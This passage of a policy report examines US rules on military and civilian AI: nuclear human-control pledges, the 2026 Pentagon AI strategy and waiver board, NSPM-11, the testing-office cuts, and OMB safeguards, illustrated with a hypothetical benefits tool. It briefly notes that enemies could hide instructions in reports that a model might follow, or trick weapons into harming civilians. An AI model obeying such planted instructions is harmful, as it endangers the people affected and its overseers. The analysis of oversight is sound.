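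| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | Statute that declares a policy | Unaffected by the 2026 memorandum |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Recommendation | No nuclear-armed state voted for it |

### Would the pledges stop anything?

The hypothetical tool that writes three-sentence summaries for warning officers would pass every international pledge in the table. The Lima wording plainly allows it, because the president still decides. An officer who reads the summary and passes it on supplies the human involvement that the 2022 wording requires. A strict reader could reply that the software has performed an action "critical to informing" the decision, and that glancing at the result is not control. The paper does not settle the matter. The UN resolution would also allow the tool, as long as someone oversaw it.

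Even Perimeter, the Soviet system that could pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker, arguably satisfies the Lima wording, because a human still had to act. The pledges clearly forbid only a system that launches with no human step. Most specialists worry more about what happens before the launch decision.

The US military already uses AI in ways that test the broader promise. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, "enabling the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". Daryl Kimball quoted the remark in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates. The commander did not say whether the data included attack warnings, but interpreting data is a large part of informing a decision. If the US government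 believes it is keeping its promise, it must think that human involvement allows for a good deal of interpretation by machines.

Kimball argues that the speed of AI may endanger human oversight of war plans as well as decisions. None of the pledges mentions war plans. A president who chose one of three options in a crisis would be making a human decision, even if software had drafted all three and discarded a fourth.

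The pledges also don't address whether warning sensors remain independent. A government could run its satellite and radar data through the same AI model and still have a human make every decision. States also define nuclear command systems differently. Su and colleagues report that the Chinese term refers mainly to command and control software, while the American definition also includes situational awareness, planning and force management. Two governments could therefore sign the same statement about NC3 and disagree about whether it covered an early-warning satellite.

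### Control with minutes left

Short decision times make the word "control" harder to define. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes three minutes to detect and assess an attack, two to connect the president, and five to get an order to the missile crews and launch. The president would have 20 minutes to think if the incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, but only two if it comes from a nearby submarine and takes 12.

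If AI cuts the first step from three minutes to one, the president has four minutes instead of two, which increases human control. But the officers in the warning centre, who might notice that something is wrong with the sensors, lose two of their three minutes. The pledges do not specify which humans should be in control, so a government could claim that either arrangement fulfils them. The faster arrangement is riskier if it leaves the officers no time for checks like those that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

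In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. Pakistan has endorsed human control over nuclear decisions, but nobody can investigate a radar track in that time. The safest form of control is probably to decide beforehand not to respond until the missile has landed, which requires confidence that enough weapons and commanders would survive.

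States have made more progress on this in the UN talks on conventional autonomous weapons. Many agree that an operator needs enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and should be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets, change the mission and interrupt it. A nuclear version of this list would have to rely almost entirely on information and judgement, because no one can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

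### Checking a promise about software

For most of these pledges, the only public evidence of compliance is that governments keep repeating them. Arms control inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot watch a president receive advice. A government that let foreigners examine its warning software could install a different version the next day.

More specific promises would help a little. A government could promise that its leader will receive no launch options until two kinds of sensor, whose data pass through separate software, have confirmed an attack, and that a named officer may reject the assessment. A rival could not verify this, but legislators, auditors and the government's own officers would have a definite standard to compare with practice, which a promise of "human control" does not give them. The 2025 resolution asks for published doctrines along these lines. Su and colleagues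 suggest that nuclear powers could also start by telling each other which features of AI systems they would find most destabilising.

Unofficial talks are a natural place to draft such definitions. Researchers from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed AI and security with each other since 2019. In June 2024, experts from the five NPT nuclear powers held an online meeting on AI and nuclear weapons, co-convened by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Biden and Xi made their affirmation less than five months later. The experts could have influenced it, but the timing does not show that they did.

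Even if experts drafted definitions, governments would still have to be willing to negotiate. In April 2026 the United States told the NPT conference that it had proposed multilateral talks on arms control and strategic stability. Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, answered that "China has no interest in" such proposals, which he called an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest nuclear arsenal.

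## Which rules speed up military deployment, and what do they do to expert review?

Outside nuclear command, the newest American rules on military AI mostly push officials to deploy it sooner. The main ones are the Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 and NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026. Neither removes the checks Congress wrote into law. But much expert review is required only by the department's own policy, and the strategy lets officials shorten, move or waive those reviews. An order from May 2025 had already cut about half the staff of the office that checks whether weapons work.

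### The January strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the strategy, a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), on 9 January. It orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" force and starts seven flagship projects. In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must rank later projects by "speed and impact".

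Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that officials must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". In AI research, it means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so he may have been telling officials to tolerate some misbehaviour by models. The word can also mean agreement between departments, in which case he was telling them to go ahead before every office had agreed. He offered no evidence for the comparison and made no exception for weapons. His claim may well be true of a tool that drafts routine emails, where mistakes do little harm, but it may not be true of a drone that picks targets.

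The strategy affects expert review most directly through the Barrier Removal Board, which the under secretary for research and engineering must set up. The board meets monthly and can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one that no law imposes. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, certification and contracting. When the board waives a required review, reviewers can still give advice but can no longer block deployment.

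The board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons programmes. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is not a statute, and the strategy does not exempt it from the board's power. Congress must receive written notice of waivers under that directive, but the strategy does not require similar notice of the board's other waivers. Authorizations to operate are harder to classify because the law requires agencies to secure their systems, but much of the detailed procedure comes from executive policy.

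Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy does not mention compensating controls, the precautions that replace a skipped requirement. If the board waived a full test of the invented drafting model, for example, it might require two analysts to check every summary for the first month. The board may set such a condition, but the strategy does not require one.

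Each part of the department has its own data, and its specialists decide who may use it. Under another rule, an office that refuses a data request from the AI office now has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary, who can resolve the matter or pass it to the deputy secretary. The specialists can still object, but they have to prove their case quickly. The deadline should expose refusals that merely protect an office's control over its data, but other refusals are harder to justify in a week. For example, supply records that are harmless individually may together reveal where a unit is going, and someone has to work through the records to demonstrate that risk.

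The strategy also bases future funding mainly on how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, both of which the AI office must measure. Military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Tying funding to use moves part of the judgement about a tool's value from testers to users, who do notice when a tool is useless. But high usage can also reflect carelessness, since an analyst who signs every draft unread will use the drafting model more than a colleague who checks and rewrites. The effect on missions would be a better measure, but it is much harder to assess, so officials may end up relying on usage.

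Suppliers' experts lose more formal power than any other experts. The strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was about this demand. Some of the limits suppliers set express moral objections, but others reflect what engineers know about a model, for instance that it often mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher. The clause overrides both kinds of limit, and the law forbids far less than a careful engineer would. For example, no statute stops a commander from relying on a summary tool that fails one night in ten.

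GenAI.mil, another of the seven projects, may change expert review more than any waiver. It is meant to give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models at all classification levels. In the invented case, the lawyers and testers became involved because the branch chief made a proposal. An analyst who already has access to GenAI.mil can paste in the night's reports and ask for a summary without making a proposal for anyone to review. Security assessors who approve the platform cannot foresee every use of it.

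Some of those uses affect oversight. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said AI had greatly reduced the time needed to write mandatory reports to Congress. The number of these reports grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Automating them makes sense if officials check the drafts, but Congress relies on them to learn what the department is doing, including with AI.

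Michael's position has also become much stronger. Inside Government Contracts (2026) reports that Hegseth named the holder of Michael's post the department's single chief technology officer, with authority to decide. The AI office, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary, is now part of Michael's organisation. Its acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that the change has let it "move much more quickly". Michael therefore supervises the office responsible for AI assurance. He also hears complaints about refused data, sets up the board that waives requirements, and is one of the three officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before development. This should make decisions faster, but it leaves fewer people who can tell him he is wrong.

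### A new model in 30 days

The strategy directs the AI office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth complained that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The rule requires only that deployment within 30 days be possible. Commands don't have to use every model, and an authorizing official can still refuse one. But the pace is "a primary procurement criterion", so suppliers have a commercial reason to meet it. The strategy gives the same status to benchmarks of "model objectivity" but not to reliability.

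Suppose a supplier releases a model on 1 March and the command wants it to draft the nightly summaries. In this invented schedule, the supplier delivers a copy for the classified network by 5 March, and security assessors have until 15 March. They can save time through reciprocity, meaning an official accepts an assessment from elsewhere in the department instead of repeating it. The strategy calls for more reciprocity. This works well for the servers and software around the model if they have not changed, but it is less useful for the model itself, which may respond differently from its predecessor to instructions that an enemy has hidden in a report.

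The testers then run the model alongside the analysts for 14 nights. If it makes no serious mistake, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it would make one on fewer than about 19 per cent of nights, so a model that failed more than one night a week could pass.

Old reports would give them a much better test. Six months of reports cover about 180 nights, and a clean result on all of them would lower the limit to about 1.7 per cent, or one night in 60. But someone has to compare each draft with several hundred reports. At three hours a draft, that would take 540 hours, or about two weeks for seven people, and the branch has three analysts. So the testers could test this tool in 30 days if they have enough staff and prepare the test before the model arrives. If four suppliers each released a new model every two months, the testers would always have two to examine.

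Thirty days is short compared with other deadlines. The strategy gave its own flagship projects six months to demonstrate a first result, and NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days just to write standard testing methods. Hegseth's complaint about security approval has some basis, since authorizations for new government systems have often taken many months. But Tillipman called the 30-day target "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing and assurance frameworks.

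### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House memorandum sets out four pillars, including adoption, adaptation and accountability. Adoption covers quick access to new models and the removal of "unnecessary barriers". Adaptation means buying commercial or open-source AI and fitting it to the task. Customizing or building systems in-house is reserved for cases where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Accountability covers the duties of commanders and agency heads under the Constitution and privacy law.

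The memorandum's "assurance" requirement matters most for expert review. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each term. A robust system, for instance, maintains its performance even "outside intended operating conditions". The Pentagon had dropped "robustness" from its AI principles in 2020, so on this point the Trump memorandum sets a stricter standard than the department chose for itself.

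The rule against suppliers disabling or altering systems without approval belongs to the same pillar. It protects units from a supplier withdrawing a model mid-operation, but it could delay a supplier that wants to repair a dangerous fault the same day. The rule might also strengthen review, since replacing one model with another is surely a material change and an official should therefore have to approve each update. Whether that official waits for test results before signing depends on the department, and the 30-day target gives the official a reason to sign without them.

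The order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies extends to subcontractors. An agency head who grants an exception must personally report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Exceptions may cover testing, so an agency could keep testing a company's model after it stops using the model for other work. The memorandum does not define the "pattern of conduct" that ends a contract. A supplier whose engineers often object to particular uses may keep quiet because it does not know how many objections make a pattern. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the policy as closer collaboration with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands.

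The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's memorandum and, almost certainly, the clause on nuclear decisions that came with it. Much of the new memorandum's detail depends on documents that officials had to write afterwards.

| Due in 2026 | Document | Responsible officials |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Revision of Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of Defense |
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director |
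| 3 September | Plan for computing power, including an AI test range | White House science adviser; budget director |
| 3 October | Faster purchasing of new models from several suppliers | Defense Department and intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of Defense, through the National Security Agency; Director of National Intelligence |
| 3 October | Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Secretary of Defense; Director of National Intelligence; National Security Agency |

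The new weapons rule was due a month before the testing methods it would presumably rely on. Two White House officials review the methods first, and agencies need to publish them only "where appropriate". The test range depends on funding from Congress.

### The missing revision of Directive 3000.09

By early December 2026 the Defense Department had apparently not published a revised directive. It may have missed the September deadline or issued a revision without releasing it, though it cleared the last edition for public release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what has changed, if anything. The latest public text is still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and is meant to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures.

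Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the president ordered the revision. Gallego (2026) credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, operate only within a set area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to study how changes might add to the risks. For example, an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed that danger, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

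A revision could also make the directive stricter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, some Agent Network tools might need the senior approval now required for certain autonomous weapons. Just Security also favours updating the directive's definitions, but not replacing them. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 edition, thinks another update makes sense because the technology is changing so fast. In his paired essays with Nguyen, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he adds that a version that is easier for the public to understand might help, though that would depend on its content.

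NSPM-11 requires an annual review of the directive. The previous edition lasted from 2012 to 2023, which is a long time in AI. But a weapon can take years to develop, so annual reviews could change the rules several times before the weapon is ready.

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with its own rules on autonomous weapons. According to Arms Control Today, the rules emphasise human judgement and responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Any that became law would be more durable, because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

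### Fewer testers

Hegseth had made the same distinction between law and policy in May 2025, when he ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to drop every function that was redundant or not required by statute. For more than forty years, this office has overseen the tests that show whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Military Times (2025) counted 94 staff before the order, 82 civilians and 12 military. The order left 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a cut of just over half. The office had been authorized to employ 126 civilians, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), so the order cut its authorized civilian positions by about three quarters.

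Hegseth said the extra functions slowed the department down, and Defense One reported his claim that the change would save $300 million a year. That is more than $6 million for each of the 48 people, so most of the saving must come from something other than salaries, probably contractors and other support for testing. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a USNI News report that put the cut to the testing office's budget at 80 per cent.

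The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). According to Scanlon's account of the audit, the number of programmes on the testing office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) instead gives 173 as the number before the order, with 90 removed afterwards. Since 265 minus 90 is close to 173, Scanlon's version is probably right. Some removals were harmless, because the testing was complete or the department had cancelled the programme. In other cases, the testing office decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

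The testing office has the least coverage of the department's fastest programmes, those on the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that skips many of the usual steps to field equipment sooner. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on this route. Two years earlier it had received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of them. GAO asked whether the law should explicitly require such oversight.

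Staff who oversee the tests told GAO that they now had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They mentioned gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving an enemy's signals and is often used against drones. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. It did not report a confirmed case, and by June 2026 the testing office was reviewing whether its staff matched its workload. Outsiders are now less likely to hear of a case because the Pentagon ended the office's public reports on weapons testing in August, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

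This office deals with weapons, so it would never have tested the drafting model. A different office has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022, but it had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to another GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that former senior defence officials thought the 2025 cuts might get weapons to the forces sooner, but that the department could lose a vital independent check. The army, navy and air force still test their own equipment, but they also want that equipment, which is the reason for having a tester outside them.

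### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities", which suggests that it could buy equipment and develop specialists much as the army or navy does. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. The department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

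Hegseth wants the command to "fuse procurement with operations" so that troops and engineers can improve weapons together in quick cycles. He cited Ukraine, where he thinks the ability to adapt has mattered more than any one type of drone. This could improve testing, because troops in the field will find faults that don't show up on a test range. But the same commander may also choose a weapon, use it and judge whether it works, while the independent office that might disagree has half its former staff.

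In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will advise on future warfare and the technology it requires. Its directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Musk and Luckey know a great deal about the technology, but their own companies could sell the Pentagon the capabilities they advise it to acquire.

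### Has expert review become optional?

*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's law school, argues that the January strategy turns oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". The strategy treats speed and oversight as a trade-off, and it gives officials wide discretion just as retirements, buyouts and layoffs are reducing the procurement staff who would have to use it well. A contracting officer, for example, must now judge a model's "objectivity" without an agreed method for measuring it. According to the paper, the risk will probably grow as more staff leave. Tillipman, who teaches at the same school, made a similar complaint about the wider government in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, writing that the administration had told agencies to treat governance "as something to sort out later".

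The paper is right about the strategy's text, since a requirement is negotiable if a monthly board can waive it. But the text doesn't show how often the board grants waivers. Two minor waivers a year would do little harm, while routinely excusing new models from testing would do a lot. Congress could find out by asking for a list of the waivers and the reasons for them.

Hegseth's best argument for speed is that delay also does harm. He wrote that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and a newer one may well be safer than the one it replaces. Suppose that the drafting model now in use makes a serious mistake one night in 20 and its successor would make one every 40 nights. Each month of delay would then give the commander nearly one extra bad summary. But the command learns which model is better by testing them, so the argument supports quick tests more than skipping them.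 It is also much weaker for a new kind of weapon, because there is no less safe AI system for it to replace.

In their essays on NSPM-11, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz see more room for review. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, denies that the memorandum is deregulation. He thinks it requires speed and safeguards together, with agencies building their own ways to evaluate models they did not make. The agencies would test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and cut it off if it went wrong. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy, especially in the emphasis on human responsibility, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Both men want Congress to stay involved.

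The essays' views are compatible with the law paper's because the essays assess the June memorandum, while the law paper criticises the January strategy. The memorandum outranks the strategy because it comes from the president, and it requires the department to bring its policies into line. A waiver that put an untested model into service would conflict with the memorandum's assurance pillar. But the adoption pillar requires the same officials to remove "unnecessary" barriers, and no one outside the department is responsible for deciding which barriers are necessary. Michael's board will probably make many of those decisions.

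Nguyen's account also depends on people and facilities that the department mostly does not have yet. He lists independent evaluation, standard methods, a test range and skilled staff. The test range is still a plan, and the two offices that most resemble an independent evaluator have lost staff or never filled their posts. The department has continued to write procedures for new technology, but it needs people with time to apply them. Harper's (2026) *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* describes one example, the guidance on AI-assisted software that took effect on 8 September.

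In a separate report on weapons testing, GAO recommended involving testers from the start of a programme's planning, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for their views throughout. Testers would also use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a weapon. For the drafting model, early involvement would mean preparing the 180 nights of old reports before the supplier released anything, because the 30-day schedule otherwise left no time for a serious test. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

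## How do civilian agencies adopt AI, and whose advice must they hear?

Civilian agencies have more complete public rules for AI than the armed forces do. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, requires them to test AI and have it independently reviewed before it plays a main part in decisions about people's rights or safety. But the only reviewer whose advice an agency must hear works for that agency, cannot stop the project, and takes part only if the agency decides that the requirement applies.

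OMB issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers how they buy it. When the White House (2025) announced them, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's rules, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that it kept many of their structures, including a chief AI officer in each agency and published inventories of AI uses.

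### What counts as high-impact

The safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's rights, health or access to public services. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, screening job applicants and deciding who receives benefits.

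To rebut the presumption that its AI is high-impact, an agency must argue in writing that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. Pointing to a human supervisor is not enough, because OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without one. Outsiders will find the agency's argument hard to check, because a caseworker's signature looks the same whether they studied the file or approved the recommendation without reading it.

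In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggests a simpler test, which is to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Officials could answer this more easily, but the test would also cover many minor tools, such as one that only transcribes an interview.

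The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies in August 2026 that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

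Suppose 500 people apply and the software recommends 20. An official may study those 20 carefully, but the software has still rejected the other 480. By OPM's reasoning, the tool should count as high-impact unless someone also reviews the 480, and an office that bought it to save time is unlikely to do that.

### A benefits tool, step by step

A hypothetical federal agency receives 40,000 applications a year for a disability benefit. It wants software that reads each application and the attached medical records, then marks the application "likely eligible", "likely ineligible" or "more evidence needed" before a caseworker decides.

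The programme manager must first classify the tool. Deciding benefit claims is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so she either accepts that label or explains in writing to the chief AI officer why it does not apply. The chief AI officer can reverse her decision at any time. She accepts the label.

Next, the agency tests the tool. If the supplier will not hand over the model, testers can submit cases and study the answers. They run 2,000 old applications from people whom the agency eventually found eligible, and the tool marks 80 of them "likely ineligible", an error rate of 4 per cent. But 30 of those errors are among the 100 handwritten applications, so the error rate is 30 per cent for handwritten applications and under 3 per cent for the rest. M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate, so the agency has to decide whether this is good enough, or whether caseworkers should handle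 handwritten forms without the tool.

The manager's team then writes an impact assessment, which must cover the expected benefit over the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. If caseworkers alone wrongly reject 6 per cent of eligible people, a tool that wrongly rejects 4 per cent could be an improvement, as long as the caseworkers correct its errors instead of adding their own.

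An independent reviewer from inside the agency, who must not have helped develop the tool, reads the assessment. The reviewer's comments must go to the official who will accept the risk, but that official may disregard them. In the terms used for weapons and security approvals, the review is a gate and its conclusions are only advice.

The rules guarantee no one else's advice on this tool as firmly. Large agencies must have an AI governance board that includes lawyers and officials responsible for privacy, civil rights and cybersecurity. The board consults outside experts only "as needed and appropriate", so it could approve the benefits tool without hearing from a specialist in disability. The agency must let users and the public send feedback, but only "where appropriate".

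The tool also needs an authorization to operate, which covers its security. An official then signs to accept the remaining risk. OMB wants this official at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. That official knows the work well but also has the most to gain from a shorter queue.

Once the tool is in use, the agency must train the caseworkers, monitor the results and repeat the assessment after any significant change. It must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. If 24,000 of the year's applicants are eligible and the tool wrongly marks 4 per cent of them as ineligible, it will make 960 mistakes. If caseworkers catch three quarters of those, 240 eligible people will still be refused. Many may not know what to challenge, because M-25-21 has no general requirement that agencies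 tell applicants when they use AI. It also creates no rights for the public, so an applicant could not sue the agency for violating it and would have to rely on other laws.

### Three ways around the safeguards

An agency that does not want to carry out all these steps has three lawful alternatives.

| Route | Who approves it | Condition | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that the tool is not high-impact | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer | The output is not a principal basis for the decision | Published summary with reasons |
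| Run a pilot | Chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration; safeguards where practicable | Central list inside the agency |
| Grant a waiver | Chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Report to OMB within 30 days; published summary; yearly renewal |

The waiver has the strictest conditions, and some agencies have tightened them further. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. But the chief AI officer, who grants waivers, is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

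Deciding that a tool is not high-impact is easier than obtaining a waiver, and it removes all the safeguards with no expiry date. A waiver lifts only the safeguards it names and must be renewed every year. A "limited" pilot can also affect many people, because M-25-21 does not define the term. If the invented agency had five offices of equal size, a three-month trial in one of them would cover 2,000 applications. Applicants should be able to opt out, but only "when possible".

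Civilian staff, like military users of GenAI.mil, can use AI without anyone proposing a new tool. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reported. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes National Archives guidance that agencies need not apply the usual retention rules to AI used for "personal convenience". If a caseworker asked a chatbot whether an applicant sounded eligible, and the agency classed the question as personal convenience, an appeals officer might find no record of it.

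### What the inventories and auditors found

In 2025, 41 civilian agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI, almost 70 per cent more than the year before. Part of the increase came from NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425, a rise a spokeswoman attributed mainly to changes in reporting. Excluding NASA, the number of reported uses still rose by about 1,000.

Agencies classed 445 of the uses, or 12 per cent, as high-impact. Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, including software that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centre, according to Government Executive (2026). Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not. OMB also collects information on waivers under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026).

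Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Among the uses that the Biden administration's rules had classed as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and the group included software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Agencies therefore still use the high-impact category, but a missed case could be serious for some of the uses they removed from it.

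More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. In December 2024, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of uses in the older categories, according to the federal website's *AI in Action*. The first figure counts any gap in the paperwork and the second counts finished assessments, so they don't prove that compliance collapsed. An agency may have tested a tool without reporting it, but outsiders cannot distinguish that agency from one that did no test. Friedler said that Veterans Affairs had published less about its precautions than in the previous year.

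Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards to every high-impact use or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Some, including the Labor Department, NASA and Veterans Affairs, had complied. Others had reclassified uses or were still finishing, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use shortly before the deadline may correct an honest mistake, but it is also the easiest way to comply on time.

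Agencies had been late before. FedScoop could find only about 20 of the M-25-21 compliance plans that agencies were supposed to publish by 30 September 2025. The Small Business Administration released its first AI inventory in March 2026, ExecutiveGov (2026) reported, although Congress had passed a law requiring inventories in 2022. GAO found that the agency had used AI since at least 2021, when it introduced a tool to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop. The agency retired that tool before it published the inventory.

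### Faster and cheaper purchasing

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, has made AI very cheap to try. Each agreement under its OneGov programme sets a discount for every agency. In August 2025 OpenAI offered agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 each. The deals have since spread to smaller suppliers. In October 2026 GSA signed its first direct OneGov agreement with a small business, a Maryland company called (US)AI, with discounts until September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

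GSA also runs a similarly named shared platform, USAi, where agencies can try models from several companies without setting up their own systems. M-25-21 directs agencies to reuse each other's code, models and performance assessments. Reuse saves work, but an assessment showing that a model summarises documents well does not show that it can read the benefits agency's handwritten forms.

A price of $1 also removes most of the usual reasons for comparing suppliers. The supplier presumably hopes to charge more later, when staff rely on its product and would find it hard to switch. M-25-22 contains protections against this kind of dependence, according to the Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that agencies collect what they learn from AI purchases and apply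 it to later ones, but agencies will learn what suppliers charge after the introductory discounts only when those discounts end.

The administration's neutrality rules, unlike the discounts, add a step to purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump ordered that language models the government buys be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025, M-26-04) implements the order by requiring agencies to ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can end the contract of a supplier that refuses to correct a violation. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

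Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that these rules ban no particular model. OMB also prescribes no single test of neutrality. The documents may be more useful for other purposes, since the technical summary often lists a model's known risks and test scores, and OMB lets agencies use such information more broadly when they compare offers.

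### When outside experts objected

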